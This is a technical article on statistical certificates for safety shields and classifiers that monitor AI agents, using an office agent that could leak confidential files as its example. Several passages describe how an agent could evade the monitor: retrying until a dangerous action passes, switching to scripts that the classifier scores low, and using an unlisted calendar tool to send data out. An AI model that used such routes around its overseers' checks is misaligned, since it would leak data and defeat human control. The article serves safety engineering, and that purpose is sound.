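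Engineers can prove the second condition mathematically. The first is harder to prove because they build the contract from sample images. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* reports tests on an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows, and the contracts also fitted new images well. This evidence is good but still a measurement, so the whole system's safety depends on how often a reading falls outside M(x).

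A contract for the office agent can allow any label for *read_public*, *send_internal* and *other*, but only the correct one for *read_confidential* and *send_external*. The second condition then holds, but the contract allows no errors on the two symbols that matter. The office agent cannot take back a leaked file, whereas a vehicle that steers slightly wrong can correct itself at the next image.

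### Confining the classifier to a few symbols

Critics of the fifth position reply that the company still wants salaries to stay private, even if the shield's guarantee excludes rules about meaning. If the shield has no symbol for this, the decision is left to the agent's own model, which is a poor alternative. When Hong and colleagues ran tests with the rules only in the prompt, 20 to 78 per cent of runs broke a rule precise enough for code to enforce. A separate classifier may well do better, and engineers can at least measure how often it fails.

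Hong and colleagues themselves recommend code wherever it works and models for the remaining rules. For the office agent, such a mixed design could look like this:

| Question | Decided by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is an e-mail internal or external? | Code | The recipient's address |
| Can a script send data out? | Code | The shell has no network access, so it cannot |
| Which files did a script open? | Code | The operating system's log |
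| Does a file carry a confidentiality mark? | Code | The file's access settings |
| Is an unmarked file confidential? | Classifier | The file's contents |

The classifier should only be able to add restrictions. It may treat an unmarked file as confidential, but it may not clear a marked one. The company is then guaranteed that the agent cannot send anything outside after reading a marked file, whatever the classifier does. For unmarked files, the guarantee still depends on the classifier's miss rate.

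This can shrink the error sum considerably. In the earlier example, 5 of every 100 proposals were confidential reads or outside e-mails, and the classifier mislabelled 2 per cent of them, which gave a bound of 10 per cent for a run of 100 steps. Suppose the five are two outside e-mails and three confidential reads, and two of the three files carry a mark. Then only the read of the unmarked file depends on the classifier. If the classifier also misses 2 per cent of unmarked files, the bound falls to 2 per cent.

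However, the unmarked files are probably the difficult ones. If the classifier made all of its earlier mistakes on them, its miss rate there was already 10 per cent, and the bound stays at 10 per cent. The mixed design reduces the sum only by the errors that the classifier used to make on cases that code now decides. Still, the engineers now have to measure the classifier only on unmarked files.

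Mistakes in the code do not behave like an error rate. Suppose the engineers forget that a calendar invitation can carry text to an outside address, and they list the calendar tool as *other* in their table. The shield then permits every such invitation, and an agent that discovers this can leak data each time it tries. Correcting that table entry fixes the problem permanently, whereas a classifier that has missed one payroll file may miss the next one too.

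## Whether calibration data resemble what the deployed agent does

Coverage levels, error rates and harm budgets all come from a calibration set, which records what one agent did at one time. Engineers usually collect it before the shield is running. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes a procedure in which the first calibration data come from an unshielded agent that picks its actions at random. The deployed agent will be shielded and won't act at random, so it will behave differently. How much this matters depends on what changes and which guarantee the company relies on.

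### A different mix or different error rates

Scarbro and Mangal call it *control-based shift* when only the situations the agent meets change, for example when it moves to the sales department and sends more outside e-mails. A *deployment shift* is a change in the error rates themselves, perhaps because the agent has a new tool, phrases its commands differently or runs on a new model.

| Claim | Different mix of symbols | Different error rates |
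|---|---|---|
| The labels obey the rule | Holds | Holds |
| The classifier is right 98% of the time | Can fail | Can fail |
| Prediction sets have 99% coverage on average | Can fail | Can fail |
| Prediction sets have 99% coverage for each symbol | Holds | Can fail |
| The rate of each label for each true symbol lies in a known interval | Holds | Can fail |
| At most 1% of proposals are harmful and pass the shield | Can fail | Can fail |
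| At most 1% of harmful actions pass the shield | Holds | Can fail |
| Symbols decided by code are correct | Holds | Holds for known tools |

The claim about labels holds after both changes because it does not concern the actions themselves. Apart from the claim about code, the others that hold under a different mix are rates within a single class, such as outside e-mails or harmful actions, and they hold only while the composition of that class stays the same. If the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of typed outside e-mails and 20 per cent of uploads by script, and uploads rise from 5 to 50 per cent of the class, the error rate for *send_external* rises from about 2 to 10.5 per cent. Engineers can recalculate the rate from their calibration data only if they measured typed e-mails and uploads separately.

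Rahman and colleagues froze a separate threshold for each role, and these thresholds stayed within their budget in new conditions, although no certificate covered them. A bound computed on ordinary data does not cover inputs chosen to defeat the classifier, so against such inputs only the claim about labels and the symbols that code decides still hold.

### How retries change the guarantee

A shield can itself change the mix of dangerous and harmless actions, because an agent may try again after a block. Suppose the agent keeps making new, independent proposals until one passes, and each proposal is dangerous with probability q and harmless otherwise. The classifier misses a dangerous proposal with probability m and blocks a harmless one with probability f.

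An attempt ends the process with a dangerous action with probability qm, and with a harmless one with probability (1 − q)(1 − f). Let p be the sum of the two. The probability that the first k − 1 attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so adding up over all possible numbers of attempts gives

P(the executed action is dangerous) = qm(1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = qm / p,

or, written out,

qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

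With a miss rate of 2 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the results are:

| q | Average number of attempts | Executed action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 34 | 68% |

Every row uses the same classifier, yet the guarantees differ widely. An agent can have a high q without being hostile, for example because its user asked it to send salary figures to an outside accountant. The miss rate would have to fall to about 0.02 per cent to bring the last row down to 2 per cent.

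A harm budget per proposal can be met even when most executed actions are dangerous. At q = 0.99, dangerous proposals that pass the shield make up qm, or 1.98 per cent, of all proposals, which is within a budget of 2 per cent. But two thirds of the executed actions are dangerous, because the shield has blocked nearly all the other proposals.

Limiting the number of attempts makes dangerous actions much rarer. If the agent must stop after three blocked attempts, the process at q = 0.99 ends with a dangerous action in 5.8 per cent of cases, a harmless one in 2.8 per cent and no action in the rest. Dangerous actions still make up 68 per cent of those executed.

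Real attempts are not independent either. A classifier usually gives identical text the same label, so repeating an attempt rarely helps the agent. An agent that learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Retries also make old calibration data misleading. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks. In 990 of them it proposes only harmless actions, and in the other ten q is 0.99. Without a shield, each task produces one proposal, and about 1 per cent of proposals are dangerous. With the shield, retries bring the total to about 341 proposals for the ten difficult tasks and about 1,042 for the others, so 24 per cent of proposals are dangerous. The share of proposals that are dangerous and pass the classifier rises from 0.02 to 0.49 per cent. A budget of 0.1 per cent that seemed ample on the old recordings would be too low by a factor of about five, even though the tasks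 and the classifier are the same.

### Recalibrating on the shielded agent

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* suggests repeatedly recalibrating on data from the shielded agent. This is the most direct fix, but the process may never converge.

An agent might prefer scripts to the mail tool whenever the shield lets scripts through. Harmful e-mails sent with the mail tool get risk scores above 0.8, while harmful scripts score around 0.3. Calibrating on data from the mail tool gives a loose threshold of about 0.8. Scripts then pass, so the agent switches to them, and calibrating on the new data gives a threshold below 0.3. This blocks most scripts, so the agent returns to the mail tool and the next round loosens the threshold again. Each threshold suits the data used to set it but not what the agent does once it is applied.

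Engineers can break this cycle by never loosening the threshold. If they choose from a finite list of thresholds, the threshold must eventually stop changing, though it may end up blocking almost everything. They can also stop after any round, freeze the shield and measure how much harm gets through on fresh runs. That measurement is valid for the frozen system even if the threshold had not converged, but engineers must repeat it for each new version of the agent.

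*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses the underlying difficulty under the name *feedback covariate shift*. Unlike in ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution of inputs depends on which calibration examples the engineers drew, as it does for the agent that switches between scripts and the mail tool.

### Reweighting the old data

New labels are expensive, so engineers may prefer to adjust the old data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example x the weight

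w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in the calibration data).

The new action also gets a weight, and its score counts as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the examples at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. If all weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration actions used the mail tool and ten were scripts, and that a retrained agent uses each half of the time. An e-mail then has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a script has a weight of 5. The ten scripts together count as much as the 90 e-mails, so the threshold depends heavily on a few examples. A common rule of thumb measures this with the *effective sample size*,

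n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 36 here instead of 100. When the new action is itself a script, it carries 5/105 of the total weight, or 4.8 per cent. No finite threshold can then guarantee more than 95.2 per cent coverage.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. After they changed the mix of test conditions, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2 per cent coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data. With the correct weights, coverage was 90.8 per cent, but it varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller.

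*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the method's coverage depends on two assumptions. The true label must depend on the input in the same way as before, and engineers must know the ratio w(x) or approximate it well. For the office agent, the first assumption holds automatically if x includes everything that determines the symbol, since each action has exactly one true symbol. But x then includes the full text of files and scripts, and nobody knows how probable a given text is.

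Engineers can estimate the ratio from unlabelled actions, for example by training a second classifier to tell old actions from new ones. The guarantee then also depends on the second classifier. They can instead describe each action only as "mail tool" or "script", as in the example above. This makes the ratio easy to estimate, but the retrained agent's scripts may send data out more often than the old agent's did, which violates the first assumption. If the agent gets a tool that never appeared in the calibration data, there are no examples of that tool to reweight.

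### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the data by learning from mistakes as they happen. Their method uses a separate error rate αₜ to build the prediction set at each step t. Once the true symbol is known, it updates the rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set omitted the true symbol and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which they set to 0.005. The next set tends to be larger after an omission and slightly smaller after a success.

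The proof takes only a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every symbol, so no omission is possible and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so an omission is certain and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then gives

|average error over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that reacts to the shield, but it takes many steps to become useful. With a target of 1 per cent, the formula allows an average error of 21 per cent over the first 1,000 steps and 2 per cent over about the first 20,000.

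Gibbs and Candès applied the method to the volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of intervals with a fixed error rate fell far below the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adjusted intervals, averaged over two-year windows, stayed close to it.

An average over two years gives a company little assurance about the next e-mail it sends. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. All the errors that the average allows could occur on the day the agent handles the payroll. The update makes this more likely, because 1,000 easy steps without an omission raise αₜ from 1 to 6 per cent, so the shield is most permissive after a long quiet period.

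The method also needs the true label after every step. Stock prices are published daily, but somebody has to read a spreadsheet to find out whether it was confidential. If nobody notices that a prediction set omitted the true label, the method records a success and makes the next set less conservative.

### Calibrating whole runs

Opoku and Banahene designed ToolChain-CRC, which counts each run as one example, for agents that retrieve documents, call tools and then write an answer. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, based for instance on whether a retrieved passage supports the answer. The score of a run with T steps is

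S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T),

so ten steps with a score of 0.05 each give a run a score of 0.40. The system accepts the run if S is at most a threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, which can mean giving up, retrieving again, calling a safer tool or asking a person.

People or trusted checks decide afterwards whether each calibration run failed at any step. The loss is 1 if a run failed and the threshold would have accepted it. The threshold then comes from the same formula as in conformal risk control, with n runs in place of n actions. If the calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable,

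P(the next run fails and the system accepts it) ≤ α.

The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the proof treats each run as a single data point. If reworded commands are common in the calibration runs, the bound includes their effect. But the runs must still be exchangeable, so retraining the agent or giving it a new tool invalidates the guarantee, just as it does for single actions.

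The method has two limitations for an office agent. The basic rule scores a finished run, which works for an answer nobody has seen yet but is too late to stop an e-mail the agent has already sent. The loss also treats every intervention as harmless. If the intervention is to retrieve again, the run continues and may still fail, and the theorem does not cover that failure.

Opoku and Banahene extend the method to agents that change. They give more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones, and require the weighted failure rate to be at most α − ε, where

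ε = √(ln(k/δ) / (2n_eff)),

k is the number of candidate thresholds and 1 − δ is the confidence. The true risk is then at most α + LW. W is a distance between the weighted calibration runs and the current ones, and L limits how quickly the risk can change with that distance. Nobody knows either number in practice. Opoku and Banahene estimate both and present the result as a reporting tool, not a certificate. Their estimate of W is the distance between the average features of the two groups. This can never be larger than W itself, so the estimate tends to be too optimistic.

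The experiments compare the method with one that scores only the final answer. These are the shares of runs that failed and that the system accepted after conditions became harder, with a target of 8 per cent:

| Experiment | Final answer only | Whole run, no adjustment for drift | ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools, 20 repetitions | 11.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use, 20 repetitions | 10.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
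| Retrieval from public text passages | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Running agent with retrieval and a counting tool | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Most of the improvement in the first three experiments came from scoring the whole run. A wrong document can lead to a confident answer, and a score that uses only the answer may not reflect the mistake. Adjusting for drift made a large difference only for the running agent. That agent is a scripted program without a language model, so the result may not hold for agents that write their own commands.

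In that last experiment, ToolChain-CRC intervened in 86.4 per cent of runs and accepted the other 13.6 per cent. If the 5.5 per cent is a share of all runs, as the definition of the loss implies, about 40 per cent of the accepted runs failed. As in the retry problem, a low share of all runs can be a high share of the runs that go ahead.

The drift theorem would not have certified this result either. The average effective sample size was 321, so at 95 per cent confidence, even with only four candidate thresholds, ε is 8.3 percentage points, more than the whole target. In a separate test of the drift estimate, the safety margin was 67.5 percentage points. The measured failure rate was only 0.3 per cent, but the system had intervened in 97.7 per cent of runs. A large margin is still a useful sign that the old data no longer apply.

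### Guarantees that hold at every moment

A company that recalibrates every week has many chances to draw an unlucky calibration set. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) point out that with 500 examples and a target error rate of 10 per cent, the true error rate under the standard method has a 48 per cent chance of exceeding the target. They want a chosen level of confidence that the true rate will stay below the target the whole time the calibration set is growing.

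To achieve this, they choose the threshold so that the error rate on the calibration data stays below the target by a safety margin. For a 10 per cent target and 90 per cent confidence, their formula allows an observed error rate of 6.6 per cent with 1,000 examples and 8.8 per cent with 10,000. A margin that only has to work once would allow 7.6 per cent with 1,000 examples. Theirs is wider because it allows recalibration at any time. They also prove that the margin cannot be much narrower, because if it shrinks faster than √(log log n / n), the true error rate is certain to exceed the target at some point.

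The method assumes independent examples from one unchanging distribution, so it protects against unlucky samples but not against an agent that has changed. A version that handles changed data needs the exact weights w(x), and Hultberg and colleagues leave for future work the cases where the weights are wrong or the model changes during use.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) deals with a model that keeps learning. Its example is a hospital assistant that answers clinical questions and is updated every week. At most 5 per cent of the answers it releases may fail a fixed check of doses and guidelines. Because this limit applies to released answers rather than all proposed ones, it caps the same failure rate that reached 68 per cent in the retry calculation.

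For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method places an imaginary bet that the threshold is safe, starting with a stake of 1. With a 5 per cent budget and a bet of 0.5, each answer that the threshold would release multiplies the stake by 1.025 if it passes the check and by 0.525 if it fails. Answers that the threshold would withhold leave the stake unchanged. If the threshold is unsafe, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A stake of 20 is therefore evidence at the 5 per cent level that the threshold is safe. Reaching 20 takes 122 passes if there are no failures, and each failure cancels about 26 passes. The actual method adapts the bet size and requires a larger stake because it tests many thresholds at once. It then uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified.

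The bet rules out only that a threshold was unsafe throughout the test. A threshold that was safe for 1,000 rounds and became unsafe after an update can qualify without contradicting Ville's inequality. The theorem therefore also assumes that the set of safe thresholds stays fairly stable. Under these conditions, the failure rate among released answers stays below the sum of the budget, an allowance for drift, and a term that shrinks as more answers are released. This bound holds at every round simultaneously.

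Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 16 deliberately difficult orderings of medical and mathematical questions. The method's failure rate never exceeded the budget, whereas releasing every answer exceeded it in all 160 streams. But the method released no answers in nine of the 16 orderings. In five further tests with models updated between rounds, it released at least half of the answers and stayed within budget in all 100 replays. The budgets in these tests ranged from 15 to 40 per cent. The replays shuffled the recorded rounds, which probably removed some of the drift.

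ToolChain-CRC uses Ville's inequality for an alarm that can stop a run before it ends. The alarm tracks a stake that grows when the observed risk is above the target, and it goes off when the stake reaches 1/δ. The inequality limits the chance of a false alarm but does not guarantee that the alarm goes off in a dangerous run.

Khosravi and Huo's certificate also depends on a check that is always right and covers withheld answers as well as released ones. If the hospital could run such a check before releasing an answer, it could withhold every answer that fails, so the method is most useful when the result of the check arrives after release. For the office agent, the closest equivalent is a person who reads the file afterwards and decides whether it was confidential. That person can be wrong, and Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect checks as an open problem.

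## How many true labels a certificate needs, and who decides them

There may be too few calibration examples even if they match the deployed agent perfectly. A symbol decided by code needs none, but certifying that a classifier has a low miss rate can take hundreds of thousands. Someone also has to decide the true symbol for each example, and people disagree about whether an action is unsafe more often than a strict certificate allows.

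### The rule of three

Suppose engineers test the classifier on n dangerous actions and it misses none of them. If its true miss rate is m and the actions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Rates that make the result less than 5 per cent likely can be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest remaining rate,

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero misses. Drug companies use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

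By this rule, certifying a miss rate of m requires testing the classifier on about 3/m dangerous actions without a miss. By the union bound, m is the risk allowed per run divided by the number of dangerous actions in the run.

| Dangerous actions per run | Risk allowed per run | Miss rate needed | Labelled dangerous actions, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 300 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.02 | 150 |
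| 100 | 10% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

The first row could describe the mixed design, in which code decides everything except whether one unmarked file is confidential. A small company could collect the 300 examples this row requires, but probably nobody could collect the number in the last row. At the same rate as the third row, conformal risk control needs a minimum of about 1,000 examples instead of 3,000, because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

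A single miss raises the requirement by more than half:

| Misses observed | 95% upper bound | Labelled dangerous actions for a rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 10 | 17/n | 17,000 |

Engineers have to choose the sample size before the test. If they plan for 3,000 actions and extend the test to 4,700 whenever they see one miss, a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.001 passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

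Good classifiers can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 actions without a miss. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 0.000035, nearly thirty times lower than the limit.

The rule applies to each subgroup separately. If the 3,000 actions include 30 uploads by script and the classifier misses none of them, the bound on its miss rate for such uploads is still about 10 per cent.

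### Where dangerous examples come from

The most convincing examples are dangerous actions from real use, but these are rare. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and only 52 dangerous ones, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. With so few examples, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 28 per cent. It would have been 5.6 per cent even if the classifier had missed none of them.

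The 52 are not a random sample either. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. The classifier may miss those more often, since an action that looks harmless to a person can also be hard for a model to classify correctly.

Random sampling would avoid this bias, but it would require much more reading. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, people have to read about three million actions to find 3,000 dangerous ones. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Reading only the actions that the classifier flags would take much less time, but the sample would leave out every dangerous action that the classifier missed.

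The second source is a staged test. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the researchers chose the dangerous commands, so there was little doubt about the true labels. But the resulting miss rate is for clearly dangerous commands, and the difficult cases in real use are probably the unclear ones.

Thirdly, a program or a language model can generate the examples. This can supply any number in the table, but the bound then holds only for actions of the kind the generator produces. For Anthropic's 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, the upper bound is about 7 per cent, far below the 17 per cent measured on real actions. More generated examples would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the real rate. A generator built on a model similar to the classifier's may also omit the leaks that the classifier misses.

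Attacks written to defeat the classifier usually give a higher miss rate than ordinary use. They help engineers find weaknesses, but once engineers have used an example to improve the classifier, they can no longer use it to certify the classifier. Apollo Research therefore kept some attacks secret and used them to retest the improved version. The 7 per cent miss rate that Anthropic reports after the improvements combines these attacks with ones it had already seen, so it may be slightly too low.

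Repeated runs of the same test can add less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the success rate. If the ten attempts at a scenario always end the same way, there are only 72 independent results and the bound is 4 per cent.

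This test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. Without auto mode, only 0.09 per cent succeeded, about two of the 2,160 attempts against the three models.

### How far annotators agree

The true symbol for the taxiing aircraft comes from its measured position, and a better instrument can settle any doubt. Labels such as "confidential" or "misleading" depend on a person's judgement, so a bound on the miss rate is a bound on how often the classifier permits what the annotators would have called dangerous.

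*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same issue for drug trials. When a trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients took part.

Agreement between annotators varies considerably across recent studies of AI agents. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed for 128 of 160 runs (80 per cent) on whether the agent had respected its stated authority and safety limits. Annotators in *AURA-Eval* (2026) were unanimous about the safety of 70 out of 84 actions. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026) gave identical scores for the risk of tool calls 91.5 per cent of the time, but for the agent's helpfulness only 49.6 per cent. Agreement was highest in *LPS-Bench* (2026), where two annotators differed on six of 216 runs.

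The annotators for *LPS-Bench* worked from safety criteria written for each case, which probably explains much of the difference. A company could likewise write down what counts as confidential. This would make the labels more consistent, but the certificate would then cover only the written criteria, which may leave out something the company cares about.

Even the best of these figures is too low for the stricter rows of the first table. If two annotators err independently and equally often, 97 per cent agreement means each is wrong about 1.4 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent agreement means each is wrong about 11 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three independent annotators would reduce the 1.4 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, but people tend to err on the same borderline cases, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller.

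Some studies exclude cases whose correct label is disputed or unclear. *LPS-Bench* left its six disputed runs out of its reference labels, and *AURA-Eval* dropped scenarios that turned out to be ambiguous. Excluding these cases makes sense when comparing models, but a deployed shield has to decide them too, so a miss rate measured without them is probably too low.

Overall agreement can also be misleading when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark ten of 1,000 actions as dangerous but never the same ones. They agree on 98 per cent of the actions and on none of the dangerous ones. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa,

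κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and here it is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests coding agents for breaches of their limits, also compared models' labels with people's. For one model, kappa was 0.85 on improper file reading but slightly below zero on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity. They are still a concern for a shield, because its miss rate is computed only from the rare actions that somebody has labeled dangerous.

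### Errors in the reference labels

Label errors can raise or lower a measured miss rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, that annotators mislabel 1 per cent of the dangerous actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and that the classifier is perfect. The annotators then label 99 of the 100 dangerous actions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones as dangerous. The classifier correctly permits those 99 harmless actions, but the test counts them as misses, so the measured miss rate is 50 per cent when the true rate is zero.

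Suppose instead that the classifier misses 20 of the 100 dangerous actions, all involving bland spreadsheets without the word "salary", and that the annotators overlook the same 20. The reference set contains only the other 80, and the classifier catches them all. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4 per cent on the miss rate, but the true rate is 20 per cent.

A wrong label that makes the classifier appear to miss is easy to find, because engineers will check each apparent miss, but there is no disagreement to prompt a check when the label and the classifier are wrong in the same way. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), in which people chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse requests that include images, checked its labels more thoroughly than most. An adjudicator reviewed the 4,032 cases in which two annotators disagreed and another 932 in which they agreed but a model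 did not. This would still not catch cases that both annotators and the model got wrong in the same way. Rechecking only the apparent misses is worse, because corrections can then only lower the measured miss rate.

### Combining model labels with human ones

Since human labels are expensive, companies already use models to judge agents. Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions from real use. In 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, the model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic does not report how often people agreed with these grades, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is real.

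Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to correct such figures. A model labels a large sample of N actions, and people label a small sample of n, which the model also labels. With f for the model's label and Y for the human one, where 1 means harmful, the estimated share of harmful actions is

(average of f over the N actions) − (average of f − Y over the n actions).

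The second average measures the model's bias and removes it. The 95 per cent interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 √(var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N).

When N is large, the width depends mainly on how often the model and the people disagree.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of the actions its shield permits are harmful. The model flags 3.3 per cent of 100,000 permitted actions. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 30 actions and people flag 20, with 18 in common. The model therefore overestimates the share by one percentage point in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 2.3 per cent, give or take 0.74 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 2.0 per cent, give or take 0.87. Getting the smaller margin of error from human labels alone would take about 400 more of them.

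The savings in human labels disappear when harmful actions are rarer than disagreements between the model and people. The interval's width depends on the share of harmful actions when only human labels are used, and on the share of disagreements when the model's labels are added. If one permitted action in a thousand is harmful and the model disagrees with people on one in a hundred, the combined method needs about ten times as many human labels as the method that uses human labels alone.

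A later version multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with the best weight its variance is never higher than with human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, and the estimate from the 1,000 labels is then as precise as one from about 2,100 human labels alone.

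The best weight has to be estimated, usually from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weighted method can therefore do worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between model and human labels is above 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.1 with 100 labels. This threshold is low, but a human sample with one harmful action can't give a reliable estimate of the correlation. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the weighted method's usual confidence intervals contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the human labels alone.

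Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, aim directly at certificates. They estimate how often the judging model flags harmful and harmless cases, and use these rates to convert a limit on true failures into a limit on flagged ones. Their formula shows when this beats human labels alone. With a limit of 25 per cent and a true failure rate of 15 per cent, a judge that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers is good enough. With a limit of 0.1 per cent and a true rate of 0.05 per cent, a judge that catches 90 per cent may wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 4,400. (The second figure is rough, because the formula uses a normal approximation that Feng and colleagues say loses precision when failures are rare.)

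The judge in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* falls far short of that. Even on the 128 runs where both annotators agreed, its answer differed from theirs 15 per cent of the time.

The rule of three also limits every method of this kind. If people check 1,000 random actions and find no harmful one that the model overlooked, such actions could still make up to 0.3 per cent of the total, and millions more model labels would not lower that bound. The interval formula does not reflect this limit, because its first term is zero when there are no disagreements. To show that the model overlooks harm in at most 0.01 per cent of actions, people have to check about 30,000 of them and again find none.

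Prediction-powered inference is more useful for monitoring fairly common problems, such as whether the share of disputed e-mails has risen from 2 to 4 per cent since last month. The e-mails that people label must be a random sample from the same log that the model labels, so a retrained agent needs a new sample. The method treats the human labels as correct. If people and the model overlook the same bland spreadsheets, the correction for those errors is zero and the estimate is wrong.
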